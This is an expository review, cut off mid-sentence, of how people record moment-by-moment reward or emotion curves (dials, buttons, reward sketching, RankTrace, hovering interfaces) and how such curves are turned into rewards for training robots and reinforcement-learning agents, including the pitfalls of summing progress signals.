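# Dense human reward annotations over whole trajectories: how reliable and informative they are

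## Dense curves, sparse labels and what it means to learn a reward

In dense reward annotation, a person rates a piece of behaviour at every moment, or nearly every moment, instead of rating it once as a whole. The person watches a robot, a film or a debate and moves a slider, turns a dial or draws a line whose height shows how well things are going. The resulting series of numbers is called an annotation curve. Psychologists collect such curves to follow emotion or attention over time. In machine learning, a program is trained on the curves to predict the human judgement, and a robot then learns to act in ways that the program rates highly. For this to be worthwhile, the curve has to measure reasonably well what the person thinks of the behaviour, and the program has to learn more from it than from simpler labels that take the same human effort.

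A single robot episode can illustrate the alternatives. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) used a robot arm over a small basket of coloured objects, and one of its tasks was to stack the green object on the red one. The arm took a new command ten times a second, so a 20-second episode has 200 steps. In a hypothetical episode of this length, the gripper first misses the green object, then grasps it at 8 seconds and at 15 seconds sets it down on the red one, where it stays.

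An annotator could mark this episode as a success, which gives one label for 200 steps. The annotator could also compare it with another episode, in which the arm drops the green object, and say that the stacking episode was better, which gives one label for two episodes. Or the annotator could draw a curve, a method Cabi and colleagues call reward sketching. In their interface, the curve runs between 0 and 1 and shows progress towards the goal, with a zone at the top for frames in which the robot has achieved it. For this episode, the curve might start near 0.1, dip at the missed grasp, climb to 0.5 when the gripper closes and enter the top zone at 15 seconds. The success mark and the comparison are called sparse labels, and the curve is called a dense label because it contains 200 numbers, one for each step.

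### Reward, return and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, or a program playing a game) tries out actions and learns which ones work well from numerical feedback, called rewards. At each step the agent is in some state, here the positions of the arm and the objects, and takes an action, here a movement of the gripper. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode to its end. Some definitions, such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), also include the rewards. Work on learning a reward leaves them out because they are what has to be learned.

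A reward is a number for a single step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. Suppose the reward in the stacking task is 1 at every step where the green object rests on the red one, and 0 otherwise. If the green object lands after 15 seconds, with 50 steps left, the return is 50. Many researchers discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one.

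A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its action in each state. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines these terms formally. Reward and value can differ greatly at the same moment. At 10 seconds, with the object in the gripper and nothing stacked yet, the reward is 0. If the policy completes the stack from such positions four times in five, and the object then rests in place for the last 50 steps, the value is 0.8 × 50 = 40. An annotator who holds the line at 0.5 at that moment is not reporting the reward in this sense, and may be reporting something closer to value.

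Stacking objects or cleaning a table doesn't come with a score that can serve as the reward, as a video game does. People can judge the behaviour, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that using their feedback directly as the reward would take far too much human time when training requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward model reduces the amount of feedback needed. It is a function, usually a neural network, that learns from a modest number of human labels to predict how a person would judge a state, a moment or a segment. It can then rate any number of steps that no person has looked at. Cabi and colleagues ran their reward model over every episode they had stored, including those the robot had recorded during other tasks, and trained the policy on the predicted rewards. Flaws in the human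 labels can therefore carry over into the robot's behaviour.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

It is fairly obvious how a curve could train a reward model: make the network reproduce the numbers. A comparison needs a further step, since the annotator has given no number at all. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that assigns a score to every item and makes the probability of a choice between two items depend on the difference between their scores. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way. Christiano and colleagues applied the model to segments, short pieces of trajectory lasting one or two seconds. For segments A and B with scores R(A) and R(B),

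P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))),

where R(A) is the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts for the steps of A, and likewise for B.

Suppose both segments last one second, or ten steps, and the reward model currently predicts 0.3 for each step of A and 0.2 for each step of B. The segments' total scores are 3 and 2, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1), about 73%. Equal scores would give 50%. Training adjusts the network to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for this pair is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator chose A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the annotator chose B. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that one answer in ten is random, with A and B equally likely. This lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction below 95%, however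 far apart the scores are.

The Bradley-Terry formula would work with any score, so adding up the rewards is a separate assumption. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), it is the basis of the most common preference model and remains appealing because it is simple and so much research already uses it. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, still score robot clips this way, with a discount of 0.9 per step.

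Knox and colleagues give a simple example of what the sum of rewards can miss. In a task where every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal, two segments of two steps each have the same sum, −2, even if the agent makes only good moves in one and only poor moves in the other. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) starts from the person's judgement of a whole trajectory and does not assume that this judgement breaks down into rewards for single moments.

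Even where the sum is the right score, many different step rewards can produce the same comparison. Segment A would still score 3 if nine of its steps earned nothing and the tenth earned 3. Adding 5 to every reward would raise both sums by 50 and leave the comparison unchanged. Nayak and colleagues note that comparisons constrain only the relative order of clips and do not fix a unique reward for each step, so in training they penalise rewards that are large or that jump from one step to the next.

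Skalse and colleagues call a reward function partially identifiable when several candidates fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. They add that this ambiguity is harmless if all the candidates lead to the same outcome in use, such as the same best policy. Many comparisons should also narrow down the candidates, because the same state appears in different segments next to different neighbours. Still, the best argument for dense labels is probably that an annotator who draws a curve shows when things got better or worse.

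### Reliability, validity and informativeness

Whether to believe the annotator about that moment depends on how reliable and valid the annotations are. Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurement gives the same result. If an annotator sketches a curve for the stacking episode on Monday and again on Friday, the two curves should match. Validity is the extent to which a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. If the annotator raises the line whenever the arm moves fast, the curve measures speed and is a poor measure of progress, even if the Monday and Friday curves match.

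Booth and Narayanan (2024), in *People make mistakes*, take both notions from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a reference work for test designers. The *Standards* treats validity as relative to a purpose, so a curve that is good enough for finding the moment of the grasp may not be good enough for training a robot. Booth and Narayanan also point out that nobody knows the true variation in a subjective quality, so studies usually report how far annotators agree with one another. Agreement is useful evidence, but it cannot establish validity, because annotators may all make the same mistake, such as treating speed as progress.

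*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the informativeness of feedback as the amount of information it provides about how to update the model, so it depends on what the model has already learned. If the arm hangs idle for 20 seconds and the reward model already predicts 0 throughout, even a perfectly reliable and valid curve of 200 zeros gives it almost no new information. Long stretches of most curves similarly add little, because each number is close to the one before it. The curve for the stacking episode therefore shouldn't be counted as 200 times as informative as a single success mark.

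How much can be learned from a curve also depends on what its heights mean. Ordinal information gives only the order, so a frame at 0.8 is better than one at 0.4, which is better than one at 0.2. Interval information also gives the relative size of the differences, so the step from 0.4 to 0.8 is twice the step from 0.2 to 0.4. Squaring the three heights gives 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, which keeps the order but makes the upper step four times the lower one. Skalse and colleagues make the same distinction for reward functions, between monotonic transformations, which preserve only the order, and positive linear scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same constant and so keeps the differences in proportion.

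If a curve is reliable only in how it orders moments, adding up its heights cannot in general settle which of two segments has the higher return, even when every moment is ranked correctly. For example, a steady segment with heights 0.5 and 0.5 has a larger sum than an uneven one with heights 0.1 and 0.8 (1.0 against 0.9). Squaring the heights keeps the four moments in the same order, but now the uneven segment has the larger sum (0.65 against 0.50).

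### A model of the annotation curve

Researchers who combine curves from several annotators often treat each curve as a distorted copy of a hidden true signal. Gupta, Audhkhasi and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling multiple time series annotations as noisy distortions of the ground truth*, gave each annotator distortions of their own. Ramakrishna, Gupta and Narayanan (2020), in *Joint Multi-Dimensional Model for Global and Time-Series Annotations*, used a filter for this purpose: a weighted sum of the present and recent values of the true signal, which can capture both rescaling and delay, with random noise on top. Booth and Narayanan write the annotation as a personal perception function applied to the true signal, and assume that this function is roughly monotonic, so that a person perceives an increase as an increase. Put together, and with a term for drift, these ideas give a simple model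 of one annotator's curve:

y(t) = Σ h(k) · f(x(t − d − k)) + b(t) + e(t), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here x(t) is the true quality of the behaviour at time t, and y(t) is the recorded rating. The function f is the annotator's personal scale. The lag d is the time between an event and the response to it. The weights h(k) add up to 1 and spread the response over several samples, because a hand and a device take time to move. The drift b(t) is a slow change in the annotator's standard, and e(t) is random noise. Each annotator has their own f, d, h, b and e.

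Suppose, to illustrate the model with invented numbers, that the true quality jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at 8.0 seconds, when the gripper closes on the green object. The annotator avoids the top of the scale, with f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x, so 0.2 stays at 0.2 but 0.8 becomes 0.5. The annotator also responds one second late and spreads the change evenly over five samples. Without drift or noise, the recorded curve stays at 0.2 through 8.9 seconds, rises by 0.06 per sample from 9.0 seconds, and reaches 0.5 at 9.4 seconds. A reward model trained to match each frame to the value recorded at that moment would learn to score the first ten frames of a successful grasp no higher than the frames before it.

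The formula effectively lists the ways a curve can be wrong. Two annotators who see the same thing can draw curves of different heights because each uses a personal scale. Reading the curves ordinally removes most of that problem, as long as f preserves order, but it doesn't remove the others. Lag attaches a rating to a later frame than the one it describes. Smoothing flattens short events, so under the five-sample average above, a slip that lasts two samples keeps only two-fifths of its depth.

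When a person's standard drifts, the same state gets one score early in a session and a different one later. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) describes how this might happen when a person watches an agent learn. The person rewards exploration at first, then scores it lower once the agent ought to know where it is going. *Pref-GUIDE* treats the standard as roughly constant only within windows of about five seconds.

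Noise is the easiest item on the list to reduce if it is independent across annotators, because averaging the curves of four annotators halves it. Averaging does not remove a delay that all four share. The formula also leaves out overshoot, where the annotator moves the line further than intended, because smoothing with positive weights cannot produce it. Booth and Narayanan count overshoot among the errors that many annotators have in common. The terms also depend on how the curve is recorded. An annotator who can pause and rewind the video, as in reward sketching, should have a lag close to zero, but may still have a personal scale and a standard that drifts.

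## How people record a curve: dials, sliders, traces and sketches

### Buttons and dials in audience research

Researchers recorded moment-by-moment judgements of radio programmes decades before anyone trained a robot on such data. Frank Stanton of the American broadcaster CBS and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld began working together in 1937 and, according to Time's *Radio*, soon started on a machine to record listeners' reactions. They called it the Program Analyzer, or Little Annie for short.

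Stanton explained how the machine worked in an interview, Columbia University Libraries' *Frank Stanton* (2006). Each listener held a green button in one hand and a red one in the other. They pressed green when they liked what they heard, red when they disliked it, and neither when they were indifferent. The buttons moved needles on a roll of paper that advanced at a steady speed, so a researcher could use a ruler to find when a listener's reaction changed, such as from liking to disliking at one minute and 13 seconds. An interviewer then went back to that point in the script and asked the listener why. Stanton thought the interviewing was the important part, since the machine only showed where the reaction changed.

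A single listener's record was a row of pluses, minuses and blanks, and a curve appeared only when researchers counted the presses of a whole group. A dial lets one person produce a curve alone. Time's *Television* describes a preview evening in Los Angeles, held while CBS was still using its green and red buttons, where guests turned a dial anticlockwise towards "very dull" or clockwise towards "very good". Mitchell (2015), in *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*, describes later dials with 9 or 100 points. In June 2007, CNN's online debate coverage showed a live graph from such dials below the video of the candidates. Papastefanou (2013), in *Reliability and Validity of RTR Measurement Device*, lists dials from 1 to 7 and sliders from 0 to 10 as the usual research equipment, and suspects that finer scales demand more mental effort.

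### Why some researchers prefer buttons

Dials give smoother and more complete data, but the data are harder to interpret because of what the device records when the person does nothing. Baggaley (1987), in *Continual Response Measurement*, distinguishes reset mode, where a response counts only while the person holds the button down, from latched mode, where the last response stands until the person gives another. Buttons can work in either mode, but a dial is always latched because it stays where the person left it.

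Suppose a viewer turns a seven-point dial to 6 in the tenth minute of a debate and doesn't touch it again for two minutes. At one reading per second, the computer stores 120 sixes. The viewer may have approved steadily, had several reactions too weak to bother recording, or forgotten about the dial. Maier (2013), in *Assessing reception and individual responses to media messages*, warns against concluding from an unmoved dial that the viewer isn't reacting. He adds that successive readings are not independent, since each depends partly on where the dial already stood. The political scientists Jürgen Maier and Thorsten Faas had earlier favored buttons, partly because, as Papastefanou reports, people tend not to keep resetting their dials.

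Buttons also let viewers record mixed feelings. If a candidate makes a good point rudely, a viewer can press the positive button and then the negative one, while a viewer with a dial has to choose a single net value. Baggaley also objected that people turn dials too far or not far enough, and he thought a few clearly labelled buttons would reduce this error.

A blank in a button record can also be ambiguous. Baggaley and a colleague showed Newfoundland fishermen a film about the seal hunt and gave them four latched buttons, from "good" to "poor". The men used almost only the two extremes, and pressed "good" repeatedly although one press would have been enough. They seemed to be marking moments they liked. For the rest of the film they were either neutral or unwilling to register a negative reaction, and no one could tell which from the record. A second group, given only two buttons and told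 to hold them down, did so without trouble, sometimes for minutes at a time. The four-point scale had been too complicated for this audience, which is a reason to test an instrument on the people who will use it.

Maier reports a comparison of dials and buttons on the second televised debate of the 2002 German election. The curves from the two devices had a correlation of 0.39 over the whole debate and up to 0.69 in key passages. Maier takes this as a sign that both devices are reliable, but Papastefanou, discussing nearly the same figures, finds them too low for that conclusion. The curves came from two separate studies, so differences in the instructions may explain part of the difference between the curves, and the result is weak evidence against either device.

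Users notice little difference between dials and buttons. Maier had students rate excerpts from a 2009 debate with either a seven-point dial or four keys, one positive and one negative for each candidate. Neither group felt very distracted, and the only significant difference was that dial users more often had to look down to check their setting during a calm debate. But Maier also found that both devices made a heated debate harder to remember, so people may be more distracted than they realise. Buttons are easier to use outside the laboratory. Papastefanou attached a small keypad to a sensor wristband so that people could rate debates in their living rooms.

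### Tracing emotion on a screen

Psychologists adopted the dial to record emotion. In 1983 Robert Levenson and John Gottman filmed married couples talking, then had each spouse watch the video and turn a dial to show how positive or negative they had felt at the time. *Tracing emotion* (Cowie, McKeown and Douglas-Cowie, 2012) describes this study as apparently the first systematic report of "tracing", its term for recording emotion as a continuous line.

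Researchers next put the scale on a screen. *FEELTRACE* (Cowie, Douglas-Cowie and colleagues, 2000) presents a program of the same name that shows a circle beside the video. The annotator uses a mouse to move a disc around the circle to report the emotion that a person in the recording appears to have. The horizontal position runs from very negative to very positive, and the vertical position from very passive to very active. The disc turns red towards the negative side, green towards the positive, yellow towards the active and blue towards the passive, and emotion words such as "bored" and "excited" mark places in the circle. A row of shrinking circles trails behind the disc, so the annotator sees the last few movements but not the whole history. The program writes a file with a time code and two coordinates on each line. In an early version, the user signalled the start by hand, so different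 people's traces of the same recording were misaligned. The later version took its time codes from the video.

To test the instrument, Cowie and colleagues had people trace 16 television clips, most of them 15 to 30 seconds long, and averaged each person's trace over each clip. The averages for one clip typically spread over about a fifth of the circle's diameter. About 25 patches of that size would fit into the circle, so the instrument distinguishes emotions roughly as finely as a vocabulary of 20 words. That is respectable for whole clips, but averaging removes most of the moment-to-moment movement, so the test shows much less about how precise a trace is at any given second.

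Two dimensions cannot separate fear from anger, because both are negative and active. Tracing three dimensions at once did not work well, so researchers turned to tracing one dimension per pass through the recording. Gtrace, the successor to FEELTRACE, has a single left-to-right scale with labelled ends, dividing lines and FEELTRACE's fading tail. In their 2012 overview, Cowie and colleagues warn that two scales with the same name but different labels can give materially different results. They also acknowledge that very little was known about the relative merits of the interfaces, which ranged from dials that annotators can use without looking to curves that they have to watch constantly.

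*Study of Interfaces for Time-Continuous Emotion Reporting* (Woodworth and Borst, 2024) compared rating displays in virtual reality, where the scale has to lie on top of the video. The displays were coloured circles and a cartoon face whose expression changes with the rating. In a preliminary test with seven people, only two correctly guessed what all four colours of one circle meant, and some users felt that four colours limited them to four answers. Five of the seven preferred to control the two dimensions with separate hands. In the main study, the type of interface had a significant effect on the ratings, so a difference between two datasets may come from the display rather than from the people or the videos.

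### Scales without limits

All of these dials and discs have end stops. An annotator who gives the first exciting scene the maximum rating cannot rate a more exciting one higher. A rating in the middle can also be hard to interpret. Baggaley noted that "fairly good" might be a considered verdict, or might express a huge improvement on the "very poor" before it.

*RankTrace* (Lopes, Yannakakis and Liapis, 2017) records a curve with no maximum or minimum. The annotator watches a recording and turns a wheel to move a line on the screen up or down. The program stores four values a second and keeps the entire past line in view, so the annotator can judge the present scene against everything that came before. Several people who had tried a version with limits had asked to go beyond them.

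Because the scale has no limits, one person's line may run from 0 to 12 and another's from 0 to 60. The usual remedy is to rescale each line so that its lowest point becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This makes the shapes comparable but discards how high the original ratings were. If the highest point in a failed robot episode came when the gripper only brushed against the object, that moment would become a 1, the same as a completed stack in another episode.

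Lopes and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore analyze how such traces change. They had 14 players of a horror game trace their tension over recordings of their own games (41 in total), then compared the traces with the players' skin conductance, a bodily sign of arousal. When they ranked all stretches of play together, the average slope of the raw trace within a stretch had a weak correlation of about 0.1 with skin conductance, and the average height had almost none. Every player used the unbounded wheel, so the experiment cannot show that unbounded scales are better than bounded ones.

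### The PAGAN comparison

*PAGAN* (Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2019) compared the interfaces themselves. PAGAN is a website where volunteers annotate videos with the up and down keys of a keyboard, using versions of three tools. RankTrace is unbounded and shows the whole past line. GTrace has a bounded scale, with marks like those of a seven-point questionnaire, and shows only a fading trace of recent positions. BTrace is the simplest and has no scale. Annotators press one key when the quality they are rating increases and the other when it decreases, and the presses stay on the screen as green and red blobs.

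Each of 36 participants rated how much arousal they perceived in three videos of about two minutes: footage from the shooter game *Apex Legends*, a trailer for the series *Game of Thrones*, and a conversation between a person and an angry virtual character. The website assigned a tool to each video at random. After removing traces with hardly any input or viewing time, Melhart and colleagues kept 92 of the 108, between 8 and 14 for each combination of tool and video. They cut the traces into three-second windows and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For RankTrace and GTrace, they calculated alpha twice, once for the average height in each window and once for the average slope.

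| Tool and reading | Game | Trailer | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankTrace, slope | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| RankTrace, height | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| GTrace, slope | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| GTrace, height | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| BTrace, sum of presses | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Melhart and colleagues favour unbounded traces that researchers analyse by their changes, but their results support this only weakly. Using whichever way of reading each tool's traces gave higher agreement, RankTrace scored 0.20 and GTrace 0.19 on the game, and 0.18 and 0.12 on the trailer, but GTrace scored higher on the conversation. BTrace, which uses two keys, had the highest agreement of all, on the game. The choice of video mattered at least as much as the tool, as participants did not agree about the conversation, which they also found the least interesting. RankTrace and GTrace differ both in their limits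 and in how much of the past they show, so even a clear advantage for one would not show which feature had helped. Melhart and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

The participants' preferences were clearer. RankTrace received 16 votes as the most intuitive tool, GTrace 8 and BTrace 5, while 17 people called BTrace the least intuitive. The BTrace result suggests that people can agree fairly well when using a tool they dislike.

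### Sketching a reward

In reward sketching, the annotator controls the pace of the video, whereas with all the instruments so far the annotator tries to keep up with the recording. In the interface that Cabi and colleagues built, the annotator sees a frame of the robot video above an empty chart, with time running from left to right and reward from 0 to 1 on the vertical axis. The cursor's horizontal position selects the frame, and its height sets the reward for that frame. Drawing to the right plays the video forward, and moving back to the left rewinds it, which is known as scrubbing. The annotator can go over the moment of the grasp several times, slowly, and cover an idle stretch in one stroke.

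A green band at the top of the chart marks success, and the line should enter it only where the robot has achieved the goal. This gives the scale one fixed point that means the same thing in every episode, unlike an unbounded trace or a dial from "dull" to "good". Below the band, each annotator still uses a personal scale.

One annotator can label hundreds of frames a minute by sketching a curve. This is much faster than scoring each frame separately, but not necessarily faster than watching the video at normal speed. At ten frames a second, a 20-second episode has 200 frames, so an annotator who labels 300 frames a minute spends about 40 seconds on it.

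Cabi and colleagues state that sketching suits tasks in which people can reliably compare two moments. It would be hard, they say, for cyclic movement such as walking and for tasks where variable speed matters. In walking, a frame from the middle of the third stride looks just like one from the thirtieth, and the later one doesn't naturally count as further along. Speed is hard to judge because a still frame doesn't show it, and an annotator who scrubs through the video sees the motion at whatever speed they scrub. Lifting, stacking and inserting objects avoid both problems because each stage looks different from the one before and the goal is visible at the end. The success of sketching on these tasks is therefore no evidence that it would work for running, pouring or driving.

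### Hovering over a scale while an agent learns

Sketching needs a finished recording, but some researchers want a person to guide an agent while it is learning. In earlier systems for doing this, the person clicked or typed "good", "neutral" or "bad", which the program turned into 1, 0 or −1. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced these inputs with a window over which the person hovers the mouse. The mouse's position gives a value at every step, which the program adds to any reward the task provides.

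Zhang and colleagues argue that hovering interrupts the person less than clicking and can express intermediate judgements. Hovering also simplifies the timing. When a person clicks occasionally, the program has to work out which of the agent's recent actions each click refers to. For the continuous signal from hovering, Zhang and colleagues assume that the person is always late by the same amount and shift the whole signal back by that amount.

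In their experiment, 50 untrained people guided agents for ten minutes in a bowling game, a treasure hunt in a maze and a game of hide-and-seek. A second network learned to imitate each person's feedback and then gave feedback in their place for another ten minutes. The agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than with reinforcement learning without a human. This shows that untrained people can give useful feedback by hovering. The experiment doesn't show how much hovering improves on pressing buttons, because the button-based system also used a different learning method.

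Zhang and colleagues show the spread of values that one person gave with each interface as evidence that hovering conveys more information. Hovering produces many more distinct values, but an unsteady hand would also produce them. The old objection to dials applies too, since the interface keeps recording the last position of a mouse at rest, whether the person still means it or has become absorbed in the game.

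### Live or replayed, bounded or unbounded, visible or hidden

Control over playback affects the timing of annotations more than whether the behaviour is live or recorded. The players who used RankTrace watched recordings at normal speed, so their annotations still lagged behind the events. Annotators who can pause and rewind, as in sketching, avoid most of that lag.

The same freedom lets hindsight affect the ratings. Two stacking episodes might look identical up to the tenth second, with the object held firmly in the gripper, but in one the robot completes the stack and in the other the object slips out at 12 seconds. A person who rates them live has to give the tenth second the same value in both. A person who has seen the endings may draw the line lower in the second episode, perhaps because the grasp now looks clumsy. A reward model that receives only the frame at 10 seconds then gets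 two different labels for the same picture and cannot distinguish the two cases. Hindsight can also improve a label, for instance when the grasp really was poor and the annotator noticed it only on the second viewing.

A bounded scale makes episodes easier to compare, but it also makes it harder for annotators to show that something is better than anything they have seen so far. A visible trace of earlier ratings helps reduce drift, because an annotator who gave the first grasp 0.4 can look back and give an equally good one 0.4 again. The trace also draws attention away from the video, which is mainly a problem when the video keeps playing during annotation. Annotators who see the whole curve may also be tempted to smooth it into a steady rise that doesn't match the robot's actual progress.

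## What a curve measures, and whether its moments add up to a verdict

An annotator who holds the line at 0.5 may be rewarding the robot's last movement, estimating how much of the task is done, predicting the outcome, or noting that the robot is doing better than usual. The interface seldom specifies which of these the annotator should do. In their study, Zhang and colleagues told participants only to assess the agents' performance. The researchers who write the learning algorithm then choose an interpretation. If theirs differs from what the annotator meant, the robot can learn the wrong behaviour even from a consistent curve drawn without delay.

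### Four readings of the same number

The interpretations differ widely, for example, at 10 seconds into the stacking episode, as the gripper carries the green object to the red one.

Zhang and colleagues treat the annotator's value as an immediate reward and use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise the discounted total of that reward and the task's own. If only finished stacks deserve a reward, the correct value at 10 seconds, when the stack is unfinished, is 0. Any positive value gives the agent an incentive, so the annotator has to anticipate everything the agent might do to collect it.

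Cabi and colleagues define the sketched value as perceived progress towards the goal, so 0.5 is sensible when the arm has grasped an object but not yet stacked it. Progress describes the current state of the scene, regardless of which movement the robot makes next.

Knox and Stone (2009) offer a third interpretation in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, which introduced a framework called TAMER. They argue that an attentive trainer already considers where an action will lead before responding to it, so the feedback labels the action's long-run value and the program doesn't need to look ahead. A TAMER agent learns a function H(s, a) that predicts the feedback for action a in state s, allowing for the trainer's delay, and picks the action with the highest prediction. This amounts to reinforcement learning with γ = 0. The predictions need not be numerically accurate, as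 long as they rank the actions in each state correctly. At 10 seconds, carrying the object onwards should get a high value and opening the gripper a low one. In two test tasks, lay people trained TAMER agents to a good policy in fewer episodes than agents needed to learn one alone.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, read feedback as improvement over what the agent currently does. Their algorithm, COACH, treats the trainer's number as an estimate of the advantage,

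A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the value of the state and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the arm has been completing the stack from this position two times in five, for a value of 0.4 × 50 = 20, and carrying the object straight across raises that to four in five, or 40. The advantage is 20. Once the arm carries the object straight across every time, V(s) is also 40 and the advantage is 0. A trainer who gives feedback in this way stops praising good behaviour when it has become routine.

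Advantages are useless as rewards to be summed, because they average zero in every state when actions are drawn from the agent's own policy. The expected sum over an episode is therefore zero for good and poor policies alike. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses the zero average to prove that a variant of COACH converges. TAMER also has trouble with such feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot that can unlearn a behaviour under TAMER when the trainer's praise tapers off. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the point beyond human trainers to any signal defined relative to the learner's current competence.

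### What people do when they train a learner

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people give feedback that a reward-maximising learner could use. Thirty-nine online participants trained virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path around a garden. Each of 24 dogs took a single step, and the participant responded on a continuous scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to treats (+1). The 24 steps covered every possible move, so the researchers could add up what a dog would earn on any route.

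One route runs along part of the path and returns to its start through the garden. Participants' feedback for this loop added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39. A dog that maximised total reward would therefore repeat the loop forever and never enter the house. Participants did expect dogs to weigh praise against scolding, since 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

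People also differed in what they rated. Seventeen participants praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 praised the dog for being anywhere it was allowed to be, even when walking along the path away from the house. Only one gave feedback that suited a reward-maximiser. Two people with the same instructions may therefore be rating different things, in which case the average of their annotation curves measures neither.

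In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, with the dog's moves scripted so that it appeared to improve. When it walked the loop on the last day, the feedback still added up to a positive total, but the total was smaller (+0.67) and fewer people gave a positive one (24 of 37). Praise for correct steps also shrank as the dog got better. After each day the participants judged the dog's ability, and their judgements closely followed its scripted error rate, with an average correlation of 0.93. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later had people interactively teach real learning algorithms, including some that maximised reward (*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, 2019). They again found a strong bias towards using feedback to signal which actions are correct.

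Praise could shrink because people get bored. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to rule this out, again with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. They told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. The dog behaved that way for two episodes. In the third, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route, and the researchers compared participants' feedback on the first step, given on a scale from −50 to 50.

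| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (crosses forbidden cells) | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright (safe but roundabout) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (shortest safe route) | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step thus drew mostly praise after bad behaviour and mostly criticism otherwise, which is good evidence that feedback depends on what the learner has been doing. The evidence that feedback equals the advantage is weaker. The "alright" dog repeated its usual roundabout route, so it was neither improving nor getting worse and its advantage was 0. The dog that used to take the best route should therefore have received the most negative feedback. Instead the "alright" dog received the lowest average, although the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. Perhaps people lose patience with a mistake they have already seen twice.

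Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but did not test this. Ji and Chen looked for the effect in the recordings of the 50 people who guided agents by hovering. They mapped short clips so that similar-looking behaviour lay close together, and found neighbouring clips with very different feedback, especially in the maze games. Changing standards would produce this pattern, but so would lag, inattention or an unsteady hand. People who sketch curves over finished recordings should change their standards less because no agent is learning while they draw, though they may well still grade a clumsy robot's episode more generously than a skilled robot's.

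### The cost of summing progress

Mistaking progress for reward can make a failure score higher than a success. Suppose a robot has to stack an object on a red one, and an annotator draws its progress perfectly for two 200-step episodes. In episode A, the curve climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over 100 steps and stays at 1 because the robot has finished the stack. In episode B, it climbs to 0.8 in 20 steps and stays there because the object has jammed against the edge of the red one. If the learner adds up the heights of each curve as rewards, A scores about 150 and B about 152.

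B, the failure, scores higher because it got near the goal sooner and then collected 0.8 at every step while idle. Without discounting, the margin is small, and A would score higher if the recording ran for one more second. Discounting widens the margin because B's early gains count for more. With γ = 0.99, the totals are about 50 for A and 62 for B. The problem is much worse if the episode stops as soon as the robot succeeds, as it does in many tasks. A then earns only about 50 in total, and the best strategy is to hover near the goal without reaching it.

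Adding up the heights isn't always harmful. Cabi and colleagues trained their policies with predicted progress as the reward for each step, and their robots learned to lift and stack. Their episodes ran for the full 200 steps unless safety required a stop, so a robot kept receiving reward after it finished a stack. If the robot can finish the task from wherever it is, finishing sooner also gives a higher sum than waiting. The sum becomes a problem when a fast route leads to a dead end, or when success ends the episode and stops the reward.

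An obvious fix is to reward only changes in progress. Episode A then scores 1 and episode B 0.8, because the changes add up to the curve's final height minus its initial height, however long the robot takes. A setback subtracts exactly the progress it undoes, so the robot cannot gain reward by going back and forth. An early program for riding a simulated bicycle shows why this subtraction matters. The program received a reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again on each lap.

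### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards can speed up learning without changing the behaviour that is best in the end. Their answer starts from a potential Φ(s), a number for each state such as its height on a progress curve. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

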